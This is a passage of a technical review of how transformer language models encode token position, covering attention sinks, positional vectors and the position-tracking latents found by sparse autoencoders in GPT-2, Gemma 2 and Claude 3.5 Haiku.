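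The size of the activation comes from training. In Llama-3.2-3B, its length grows from 1.1 at the embedding to 20 after the first layer and 594 by layer 5, then stays there until it drops to 248 at the end. In Mistral, it grows from 0.14 to 6 to 265. The lengths of 594 and 265 are both about 14 times the typical length at other positions in the same layer.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models build this vector. They deleted the BOS token, so that an ordinary word stood at position 0, and measured the length of the first attention layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.87 at position 0, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. They model the value vectors as unit vectors that share a common direction, each with cosine $\alpha$ to it. An output $c$ with attention weights $p_k$ then has an expected squared length of

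$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k p_k^2.$$

The sum is 1 when all the weight is on one token and smaller when the head spreads its weight. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so it gets the longest output. With $\alpha = 0$ and even attention, this is the shrinking running average seen in models without positional encoding. The MLPs of the first two layers then detect the difference in length and amplify it into a long vector whose direction is nearly the same in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes an abrupt amplification of the first token, after which its direction hardly depends on the input.

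Many heads then direct most of their attention to this vector, which makes the first token an attention sink. Researchers disagree about whether the sink follows the position or the BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 and found that the sink moved with it, reaching a maximum average weight of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. In Llama, though, position 0 kept a weight of 0.59. When they replaced BOS at position 0 with an uncommon word, the weight there fell below 0.05 in Llama.

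Peng and colleagues found the opposite in the same Llama model. With BOS deleted, 91% of the heads from the third layer on still gave position 0 a weight above 0.3, about the same as with BOS. In Mistral, deleting BOS lowered the share from 88% to 2%, so the two studies agree on that model. Peng and colleagues' account of the first two layers explains how a sink could form in Llama without BOS, but neither study explains why an uncommon word should prevent it.

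In Qwen, the sink passes on the identity of the first token. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and examined the outputs of 20 sink-reading heads at position 64. For two heads in layer 5, the first token's identity accounted for 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of their output. Most of the other heads gave results too unstable to use.

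Rotary heads can also get absolute position directly from a fixed landmark at position 0. For a query at position $i$ and the key at position 0, the score is $q^\top R(-i)\,k_0$, where the offset equals the query's position. A head that recognises the first token can therefore vary its attention to that token with absolute position, using only the relative encoding. This follows from the algebra, but Ruscio and colleagues did not test how many heads do it.

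### How much the first token explains

To test the first token's role, Ruscio and colleagues intervened on position 0 in Llama-3.2-3B and recorded leakage for queries at positions 0 to 4. They ran all the interventions with the mask removed, which gave a starting value of 0.115. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding cut leakage by about 40%, to 0.068. Leaving the embedding unchanged and replacing the activation at layer 11 with an average from the middle of the same text cut it by 22%, to 0.089. Making the same replacement at every layer raised leakage to 0.147. They attribute the rise to the replacement vectors, which differ between texts, whereas the activation at position 0 is normally the same in every text.

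Without the mask, position 0 attends to the whole text, so its embedding no longer determines its activation. The experiment shows that the BOS embedding matters for early leakage, but it does not test the closed trajectory that the mask creates. The 40% reduction is relative to the leakage that remains without the mask. That reduction, 0.047, is about 16% of the 0.288 leakage measured in this range with the mask in place.

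Nobody has identified the sources of the other 60%. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that normalisation interacts with activations in the middle of the text that vary with position, and that layers accumulate position-dependent writes, but they tested neither idea. The edge of the unmasked text is another candidate. The replacement token is also a candidate, since a random word at position 0 can still serve as a landmark for the start of the text.

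### No single position direction

Ruscio and colleagues also tried to remove the leakage from Llama-3.2-1B with narrower interventions. Projecting out the direction that best predicts position reduced average leakage by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads as a control reduced it by 17%.

The control result is hard to reconcile with a simple account based on sink-reading heads, and it shows that the measure falls under general damage to the model. The 3% reduction needs a different comparison, because deleting a direction from the stream cannot affect the softmax denominator. Ruscio and colleagues estimate that the stream accounts for only 18% of the leakage in this model, so even a perfect deletion could not remove much more than that. The single direction removed about a sixth of the stream's share.

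A rotary model's position signal is spread over many directions, so a probe that predicts position well may have found only one of them. Later layers can also restore the signal after a direction is deleted, because the mask and the first token are still there. A sparse dictionary trained on such a stream will probably need several latents for position.

### Positional vectors within and beyond the training length

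Dong and colleagues had already found in 2024 that position information spreads from the first few tokens. They continued training versions of TinyLlama, including one with rotary embeddings and one with no positional encoding, on 50 billion tokens in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Since only the first four or so tokens have distinct mean activations after the first layer, they tested whether later tokens depend on them. In some runs they removed the whole mean vector at a position from the value vectors that attention reads, and in others only its offset, the difference between that vector and the overall mean. They then compared the mean activations at positions beyond 256 with the originals. The table gives the cosine similarity and then the model's perplexity.

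| Removed from the value vectors | No positional encoding | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 7.56 | 1, 6.06 |
| Everything, first 4 tokens | −0.16, over 1,000 | 0.84, 11.98 |
| Everything, tokens 4 to 256 | 0.98, 8.97 | 0.99, 6.44 |
| Whole mean vector, first 4 tokens | −0.18, over 1,000 | 0.85, 12.28 |
| Whole mean vector, tokens 4 to 256 | 0.91, 13.36 | 0.99, 6.24 |
| Offset only, first 4 tokens | −0.18, over 1,000 | 0.17, over 1,000 |
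| Offset only, tokens 4 to 256 | 0.90, 10.23 | 0.99, 6.11 |
| Text-dependent part, first 4 tokens | 0.999, 8.20 | 0.997, 6.63 |

In the model without positional encoding, later positions lose their usual vectors when the first four tokens stop contributing. The rotary model's vectors stay similar to the originals (cosine 0.84), so it has other ways to form them, though some of that similarity may come from the overall mean activation, which these averages include. Like Llama 3 8B, the rotary model breaks down only when the first tokens lose their offset but keep the overall mean.

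In a version with no positional encoding and a window of 512 tokens, the number of positions with a distinct mean grows by 512 with each layer, matching how far information from the start of the text can have travelled. Attention also depends on these means. In the rotary version, removing them from the queries and keys sharply lowers the attention scores on the first tokens and smooths out the usual decline with distance. Dong and colleagues show this for one head in the fifth layer and report similar results in many others.

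The position averages also change when a text runs past the training length. On books from PG-19, the rotary version's perplexity was 10.17 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. Only two versions kept a steady perplexity on texts of 8,192 tokens, one with rotary embeddings and a 512-token window, and the other with no positional encoding and an 80-token window. In both, the averages beyond position 2,048 stayed close to those within the training range.

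Dynamic NTK, a method that slows the rotation as the text lengthens, lowers the rotary version's perplexity at 4,096 tokens to 10.45. It also stretches the position averages. When Dong and colleagues doubled the length, the average at a given position matched the original average at about half that position, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The rotation and the stream's position signal are evidently linked, although the rotation itself adds nothing to the stream.

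For the version without positional encoding, Dong and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar position averages cause the failure. At layer 4, they replaced the average at every position after the fourth with one from a copy of the averages stretched to twice the length and enlarged by 10%. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, though at 2,048 it rose from 11.92 to 13.54. This is good evidence that later layers use the position averages. They did not repeat the test on the rotary version, where distances between tokens that never occurred in training could cause the failure on their own. The rotary version with a 512-token window is stable, but this does not show whether the distances or the averages cause the failure, because the window keeps both within the range seen in training.

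## Position latents in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2

At GPT-2's input, each residual stream activation is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained there can be checked against known components. Deeper layers have no such known decomposition, and the evidence about them is more limited.

### A layer with a known answer

Joseph Bloom trained one dictionary on the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small. The *0-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists 24,576 latents for the input layer and a training length of 128 tokens. Training therefore covered only the first 128 of the 1,024 rows of $W_{\text{pos}}$, and the dictionary reconstructs later positions badly. The model card *GPT2 Small SAEs* lists the other training settings, including 300 million tokens of web text and a coefficient of 8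 × 10⁻⁵ on the L1 penalty on the sum of the activations.

With 50,257 tokens and 128 positions, there are 6,432,896 possible inputs, few enough to run every one through the encoder without needing any text. Each token then occurs exactly once at each position, which removes the confound between position and content that affects probes and position averages.

Before the ReLU, latent $i$ computes an exact sum of a token part and a position part:

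$$a_i = w_i\cdot W_E[\text{tok}] + w_i\cdot W_{\text{pos}}[\text{pos}] + b_i.$$

The hypothesis is that the activation after the ReLU also splits, and that each latent keeps only one of the parts:

$$f_i(\text{tok},\text{pos}) = g_i(\text{tok}) + h_i(\text{pos}), \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ or } \ h_i = 0.$$

This could easily fail. Suppose a latent has a bias of −5, and the word "the" and any position near the start each add 3. Its activation is then 1 on an early "the" and 0 everywhere else. This latent depends on both word and position, so neither $g_i$ nor $h_i$ alone could describe it.

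### About 50 latents for position

The position score of a latent is its mean activation over all tokens, taken at the position where that mean is highest:

$$p_i = \max_{\text{pos}}\ \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tok}}\ f_i(\text{tok},\text{pos}).$$

A token latent with an activation of 10 on five words in the vocabulary scores 0.001, while a latent with an activation of 2 on every token at positions 40 to 70 scores 2. In the input-layer dictionary the scores fall off steeply, and only about 50 latents (0.2% of the total) score well above the rest. Their activations barely change across tokens at a given position, while the token latents' activations stay steady across positions. The two groups are almost entirely disjoint, as the hypothesis predicts.

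A latent that fired equally on every token at every position would get a high score without tracking position. Plots of activation against position rule this out for the latents that people have inspected, but the share of a latent's variance that position explains would be a better measure. It would be close to 1 for a position latent, close to 0 for a token latent, and 0 for a latent whose activation never changes.

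Before the ReLU, a typical position latent's input is close to a sine wave in $t$. The wave rises above zero only once within the 128 positions, so the ReLU leaves a single bump over a range of neighbouring positions. Together the bumps cover the whole training length. Each of the first few positions has its own latent, sometimes several, and these fire more strongly than the latents for later positions. Most of the GPT-2 position latents are active only within a range, whereas those that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 are dense and track distance from a boundary.

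### Why word and position stay separate

How cleanly latents split into words and positions depends on the width of the dictionary as well as on GPT-2. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty when no encoder limits the choice of latent activations. If two latents fire on one GPT-2 activation, a single latent pointing along that activation reconstructs it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty, if the dictionary has room for it. For example, if a token vector has length 3 and a perpendicular position vector has length 4, separate latents have a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent for that word at that position has an activation of 5.

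Given unlimited width, the sparsity penalty would favour one latent for every combination of word and position. That would take over six million latents, whereas separate lists of words and positions need at most 50,385. This dictionary has 24,576 latents, fewer than one per word, so it benefits from sharing them. The near-perfect separation is good evidence that an SAE can find the two parts when its width is limited, but it doesn't guarantee that a much wider one would keep them apart. The first combinations worth adding would be very common words at the earliest positions.

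### Why a smooth curve becomes a row of ranges

Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle with a period of 512, roughly one turn of GPT-2's helix. A latent whose encoder weights point towards position $c$ receives an input proportional to $\cos(2\pi(t-c)/512)$, less whatever its bias subtracts. If it fires wherever the cosine exceeds $\theta$, its range is

$$\frac{512}{\pi}\arccos\theta$$

positions wide. A threshold of 0.98 gives about 33 positions and a threshold of 0.9 about 73. The table also gives the share of the position vector's squared length that the latent's direction misses, assuming that the latent's activation is the vector's exact projection onto it.

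| Threshold $\theta$ | Positions covered | Latents for the whole circle | Missed at the edge of the range | Missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 17 | 32 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.98 | 33 | 16 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 73 | 7 | 19% | 6.5% |

These counts are minimums. A real ReLU latent's activation fades to zero towards the edges of its range, so neighbouring ranges have to overlap.

Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the ranges, because four latents along the two axes of the plane, one for each direction, rebuild every point on the circle exactly. The L1 penalty makes the difference. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the two nearest to a point can always rebuild it exactly, and the average total activation for a circle of radius 1 is

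$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.273 for 4 latents, 1.055 for 8, 1.013 for 16 and 1.003 for 32. Adding latents lowers this value because each point then lies closer to some latent's direction, but the reductions soon become tiny. The excess over 1 falls by about a factor of four each time the number of latents doubles.

The strength of the penalty also affects the number of latents. In Dorrell's analysis, an extra latent lowers the loss only if the reconstruction misses some activation by more than $\lambda$, the penalty's weight in the loss, and activations within $\lambda$ of the decoder's bias need no latent. A heavier penalty therefore leaves some parts of a small curve without a latent.

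Curvature is the other factor. Dorrell proves that a signal along a straight line needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions, however wide the dictionary is. Along a curve, the direction changes at every point, so the faster the curve turns, the fewer positions each latent covers. At a threshold of 0.98, a period of 128 would reduce the range from 33 positions to about 8. If neighbouring position vectors were more than 11.5 degrees apart, each latent would cover only one position.

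The first 100 or so rows of $W_{\text{pos}}$ are further apart than later ones, which fits the dedicated latents at the start of the text and probably explains much of the total number of position latents. On the ideal circle, four latents with ranges of 33 positions would cover the 128-token window, far fewer than the 50 or so in the dictionary. But most of that window lies on the part of the curve where the ideal circle fits worst. Some of the extra latents may also be duplicates, because two latents that share a direction can divide the activation between them without increasing the L1 loss.

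Dorrell's results also suggest why the ranges sit side by side. At an optimum, no latent can be active only while another one is, unless the two point the same way. Suppose a dictionary has a coarse latent for positions 0 to 40 and a fine one, pointing in a different direction, for positions 10 to 20. The loss is lower if the fine latent takes over its positions and leaves a gap in the coarse one, or if the coarse latent splits up. A strict hierarchy of ranges is therefore unstable, even if the model uses position at several scales.

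### How the number of ranges should grow with width

If sparsity pressure produces the ranges, the number of position latents should grow predictably as the dictionary gets wider. The available dictionaries don't settle whether it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes eight for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, but all are for layer 8, and the paper does not count position latents.

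In theory, the number of latents an SAE can usefully devote to a feature depends on the shape of the data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as the SAEs divided the circle more finely, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. When the points lay at varying distances from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

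GPT-2's input is closer to the hollow circle, because the model adds exactly the same vector at a given position every time. This suggests that the number of position latents there should grow as the autoencoder gets wider. In deeper layers, the strength of the position signal may vary with the text, in which case a few latents along the axes could be enough to represent position. Michaud and colleagues did not test position, but they regard variation in strength as the more realistic case for features in general.

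Their model of how an SAE divides its latents among features gives a rough rate of growth. Each new latent goes wherever it reduces the loss most. On the ideal circle, the saving from one more position latent falls as $1/n^3$, where $n$ is the number already there, because the excess cost falls as $1/n^2$. The saving from a latent for a new feature is proportional to how often the feature occurs. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a dictionary of width $N$ balances the two when

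$$n \propto N^{(1+\alpha)/3}.$$

Michaud and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in one simulation, which makes $n$ grow as the square root of the width. At GPT-2's input the competing features are words, whose frequencies fall roughly as $1/i$, so $\alpha$ is near 0 and $n$ more likely grows as the cube root of the width. Doubling the width to 49,152 would raise the number of position latents from about 50 to about 63 under the cube root, or 71 under the square root.

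The forecast can't hold much beyond that, because past 50,257 latents every token could have its own, and the rest would go to finer ranges of positions or to particular tokens at particular positions. At most 128 position latents could be useful, since the training window contains no more than 128 distinct position vectors. Training a few dictionaries at the input and counting their position latents would test the forecast with little compute, because the complete set of inputs is available.

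Close neighbours among decoder directions would be circumstantial evidence that many latents divide a small curve. On the ideal circle, 16 latents would be 22.5 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and 32 would have a similarity of 0.98. In published dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found no large share of latents with such close neighbours. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the nearest neighbours never fired. Latents in that model therefore don't usually divide curves finely, though a group of 50 that did would be easy to miss among tens of thousands.

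### What a list of ranges leaves out

Describing each position latent by where it fires, such as "active at positions 40 to 70", can be accurate and still miss that the latents lie along a curve. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (June 2024) makes this argument more generally. Explaining an activation space by listing its features and when each one fires assumes that their directions can be anything nearly perpendicular. In practice, the arrangement of the directions carries information. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in order.

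If 16 range latents are spaced evenly around an ideal circle, the decoder directions of latents one, two, three and four steps apart have cosine similarities of 0.92, 0.71, 0.38 and 0. If all 16 directions were replaced with perpendicular ones, each latent would still fire on the same positions and keep the same description. But the similarities would all be zero, so a head could no longer compute distance from a dot product between positions. The previous-token head in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, which reads along the tangent of the curve, would lose the steady slope it depends on.

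Adding the decoder matrix to the list would restore the geometry. Apollo Research rejects this as an explanation because nobody understands what the matrix contains, and the model's weights would reproduce the activations equally well.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a partial reply, which is to interpret groups of latents together. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curved structure:

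- In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and all of them fire along its whole length.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and the sets of active latents at different points hardly overlap.
- In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no compact group accounts for the curve.

The synthetic data mixed 48 shapes, including circles and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capture when they allowed about four active latents per input, and did worse with fewer or more. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE showed dilution, meaning they needed far more latents to represent a structure than it had dimensions. Along the curve for calendar years, latents fired over smooth, overlapping ranges, and some fired every ten years, in response to the year's last digit.

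GPT-2's position latents look mostly like shattering, with some redundancy at the first few positions. The 128-token window may have kept them simple, because it covers only a quarter turn of the ideal circle, so no latent could fire on two turns. A dictionary trained on all 1,024 positions might have latents that fire once per turn, like those for the last digit of a year, unless the helix's third direction separated the turns.

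To find the groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fit a model to the pattern of which latents are on or off. Writing $s_i = 1$ for an active latent and −1 for a silent one, they use

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents once the others are taken into account. Range latents that exclude one another get strongly negative links, and latents that span a curve together get positive ones, so either kind of link can reveal a group. In a test with days, colours and temperatures, both these links and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three groups cleanly, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Projecting the activations onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions showed the original curve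 best.

This answers part of the objection. For GPT-2's range latents, overlaps between neighbours would give their order along the text, and the group's directions would show the bend. But the group's geometry still comes from the decoder matrix, and someone has to recognise the shape. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping latents afterwards an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. GPT-2's input would be a good place to measure how unreliable it is, because the result can be compared with the true curve there.

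### Position in the deeper dictionaries

The separation into pure token and pure position latents should not last far above the input, because attention and the MLPs write vectors that depend on both. Dorrell found examples of what replaces it by running Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, which also has 24,576 latents, on 512 passages of 128 tokens from web text, without the BOS token. Latent 16021 fires on 6 to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. Latent 4760 fires more often at late positions, on 9 to 22% of tokens.

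Latent 16021 fires almost only on early tokens, but not on all of them. If a latent were simply on or off, fired on 20% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions, and never fired at the other 87, position would explain only about 15% of its variance. Latents like this depend on position but are not position latents in the sense used here, and a search based on mean activation would rank them far below the bumps at the input.

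The same latents behave differently when the layer-8 dictionary is applied to activations from earlier layers. At layer 6, latent 16021 fires on every token in the first 40 positions. At layer 4, latent 4760 fires on 99 to 100% of tokens beyond position 40. The position signal could be stronger or cleaner in those layers, but the change may partly reflect the dictionary's poorer fit. The dictionary leaves 47% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 and 77% at layer 4, compared with 14% at layer 8.

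The training objective may also affect what share of the latents in a deeper layer's dictionary encode position. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct its input activation, while an end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the network's output and, in the version tested here, the activations at later layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares the two at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries that degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts. On a two-dimensional map of both sets of latents, one region contains 91 latents from the ordinary SAE and 18 from the end-to-end one. Many of these seem to fire on late positions, or on miscellaneous tokens only when they come late.

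If the difference is real, much of the position signal in layer 6 is large enough that an ordinary SAE uses latents to represent it, but has little effect on later layers or the output. The map is weak evidence for the difference, because the end-to-end SAE's position latents may lie elsewhere on it, and nobody scored the latents in the region for their dependence on position.

### Mean activations that oscillate with position

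*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) looked for positional information in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small by averaging the activations of the whole dictionary at each token position, without picking out individual latents. In Bloom's ReLU dictionary for the last layer, the average is much higher at the first token than at the rest, and the other averages rise and fall about twice over the text, which matches the helix's roughly two turns in 1,024 positions.

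The study then trained TopK dictionaries on every layer, normalising the inputs to reduce the influence of the first token. Most layers again show two cycles, but layers 1 to 3 show four. Setting the position embeddings to zero, or shuffling them among the 1,024 positions, removes the pattern.

This is good evidence that the oscillation originates in $W_{\text{pos}}$. Zeroing and shuffling both raise the model's loss and the SAE's reconstruction error, so some of the change could come from general damage. Shuffling does less harm and is the better control, and sorting the shuffled results back into the original row order would strengthen it. If latents respond directly to the row of $W_{\text{pos}}$ that each token receives, this sorting should restore the oscillation, at least in the early layers.

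The averages do not show that any particular latent tracks position. Evenly spaced, identical range latents would produce a flat average, since one takes over as another fades. A wave appears only if total activation varies along the curve. The TopK dictionaries have the same number of active latents at every token, so their wave must come from differences in activation size. The baseline dictionaries were trained on 128-token sequences, so much of the plotted range lies beyond the positions they were trained on.

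The author speculates that the frequency doubles because position latents are mainly active in the early layers, which creates two sets of latents in different subspaces. The evidence is indirect. In the ReLU dictionaries, latents in layers 0 to 3 divide into a high-activation group and a low-activation group. Dictionaries for neighbouring early layers also share fewer latents than those for later layers, which would fit a set of latents that soon disappears. But the author points out that the two groups could instead come from single-token latents, which would also be common just above the token embeddings.

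A simpler mechanism can double the frequency inside the dictionary. SAE activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary may represent one axis of the helix with two latents that point in opposite directions. One responds to the positive half of the wave and the other to the negative half, and their sum is

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\omega t) + \text{ReLU}(-\cos\omega t) = |\cos\omega t|,$$

which peaks twice per turn, giving four peaks over two turns. A single unpaired latent would peak only once per turn. This doesn't explain why the doubling appears only in layers 1 to 3, but it requires no extra operation in GPT-2. Plotting the strongest position-dependent latents of those layers one at a time would show whether they come in opposite pairs.

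## Position-tracking latents in dictionaries of rotary models

Researchers can check GPT-2's position latents against its table of position embeddings. Rotary models have no such table, so researchers have to identify position latents by how they behave on text, and searches with different criteria have found very different latents.

### Dense latents that measure distance from a boundary

Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of rotary models. Sun and colleagues looked for dense latents that track position in its Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, which have about 16,000 latents each. They ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction. For each latent, they computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the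 last newline and the start of the input, which stand in for the start of the sentence, the paragraph and the text. They counted a latent as tracking a boundary if its |ρ| for that boundary was above 0.4.

They used the projection because a JumpReLU latent outputs zero below its threshold, even if the stream still varies with position along the latent's direction. Spearman's ρ compares rankings, so it reaches 1 or −1 whenever the projection rises or falls at every step, however unevenly. This suits signals that attention creates, such as a head's weight on BOS, which can fall at every position. Without noise, ρ is then −1, even though a straight line fits the weight poorly.

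Sentence and paragraph trackers appear mainly before layer 10, while trackers of distance from the start of the text appear at all layers. In layer 5, latent 4341 activates at the beginnings of sentences, latent 8680 activates at the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 tracks distance from the start of the input. When Sun and colleagues added extra formatting newlines to a passage, the activation pattern of latent 8680 did not follow them. They take this to mean that the direction tracks real paragraph breaks, for which newlines are only a proxy. They also suggest that such latents are dense because predicting a full stop requires information about how far the sentence has run, which is relevant at every token.

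The threshold is lenient, since a ρ of 0.4 means that distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. Position therefore need not explain most of a tracker's activation, whereas it does for a position latent. The proxies are also imprecise, because full stops occur in abbreviations and decimal numbers, and some sentences end in a question mark. Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so latents that correlate with one also correlate with the other, and Sun and colleagues found the two groups hard to tell apart. Their count by layer treats a latent that passes both tests as a sentence tracker, so the number of paragraph trackers is uncertain. Comparing tokens that are equally far from the last full stop, but in different sentences of a paragraph, would separate the two groups.

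All of this evidence is correlational. Sun and colleagues changed the topic of generated text by steering other dense latents, but they did not intervene on the position latents. Their explanation predicts that pushing a sentence tracker towards its late-sentence value should make a full stop more likely.

### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score latent $i$ by its best match among the other latents:

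$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\,\cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big).$$

The score is close to 1 when the two latents have nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder weights. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

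A pair of latents can represent a signal along a line. Suppose the stream contains $c\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $c$ rises steadily from −1 at the start of a text to 1 at the end. One latent with direction $u$ can represent the signal in the late half of the text, and another with direction $-u$ can represent it in the early half, as with an axis of GPT-2's helix. A single latent could also cover the whole line if the decoder's bias moved to $-u$, since its activation would then run from 0 to 2.

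The pair incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than the single latent. If the dictionary leaves a latent silent wherever it would contribute less than 0.2, both latents in the pair are silent for $c$ between −0.2 and 0.2, which is 20% of the tokens, and each fires on 40%. The single latent is silent only for $c$ below −0.8, or 10% of the tokens. The difference would be larger if values near the middle were more common than values at the ends.

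The two members of a pair have opposite correlations with distance, and the test uses the absolute value of ρ, so it can count one direction in the stream twice. It is unclear how often this happens among the position trackers. Sun and colleagues mention layers 16 and 25 of Gemma when they describe the pairs, while the sentence and paragraph trackers are mostly in earlier layers.

### What the retraining test covers

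Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, with 1 billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new dictionary had dense latents again. Both results held at two dictionary widths. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the first retrained dictionary should have had them too.

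The control matches the number of latents but not the variance, and the dense subspace probably carries far more variance. The test is still good evidence that dense latents at layer 25 reflect something in the residual stream.

Removing latents at layer 25 reveals little about the early position trackers. At that layer, 40% of the dense latents align with directions that barely affect the choice of next token, and 20% favour next tokens with a particular first letter. The sentence and paragraph trackers belong to earlier layers, and the dense latents of layers 0 to 4 span a very different subspace from those of the last few layers. Of the position trackers, only the start-of-text ones, which occur at every layer, could have been among the latents removed.

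Repeating the test at layer 5 would fill this gap, but the test covers only the subspace as a whole, not the individual latents. Dense latents are active together so often that many different sets of directions within the subspace would reconstruct the activations about equally well. A dictionary could therefore mix the model's signals for sentence and paragraph position across two latents, neither of which matches either signal. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two kinds of tracker are hard to separate.

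### A count of characters covered by ten latents

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a position that a model has to track precisely, the number of characters since the last line break. Some texts, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the newline, a model needs this count, the line width, and the length of the next word. Tokens vary in length, so no positional encoding supplies the character count.

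Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the newlines from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers do not say how Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes position, so their study alone cannot show what rotary models do.

Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. They averaged each latent's activation over tokens with the same character count and found ten latents with smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at any given count, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

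The latents divide up a curve, as GPT-2's position latents do. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions account for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions. The ten latents alone reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

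A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. After layer 1, a probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but that requires only a direction along which the count increases steadily. Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and interventions and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Examining the latents led them to the character count instead.

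Attention to the last newline is the first step in producing the curve. Several layer-0 heads attend to the newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens, each switching at a different distance. Their attention to the newline falls with distance much as attention to BOS does. Each head estimates the character count from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. Five layer-0 heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

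Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. This counts against the idea that wider dictionaries keep dividing a curve more finely, though some latents did split by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the ranges. Noise may also be a reason, since a probe for the exact count after layer 1 is typically off by about 5 characters, so very narrow ranges would help little. The position vectors at GPT-2's input, by contrast, have no noise.

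### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by deleting, at one early layer, the directions that hold most of the curve's variance. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension. Deleting the curve's directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. A random subspace is a weak control, but general damage would also have raised the loss on other tokens, so the narrow effect is strong evidence that the model uses the deleted directions for line breaking.

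In a second experiment they changed the count. With $\mu_c$ as the average activation at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ of a token by

$$a - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c.$$

The prompt had reached 42 characters of a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They edited the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers, keeping the two counts 6 characters apart, and varied $c$. Changing the stream only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is more informative than a deletion, because the edited activation still represents a plausible count. However, the result comes from a single prompt, and both experiments edit the subspace rather than the ten latents, so the evidence for the latents is how closely they reconstruct the curve.

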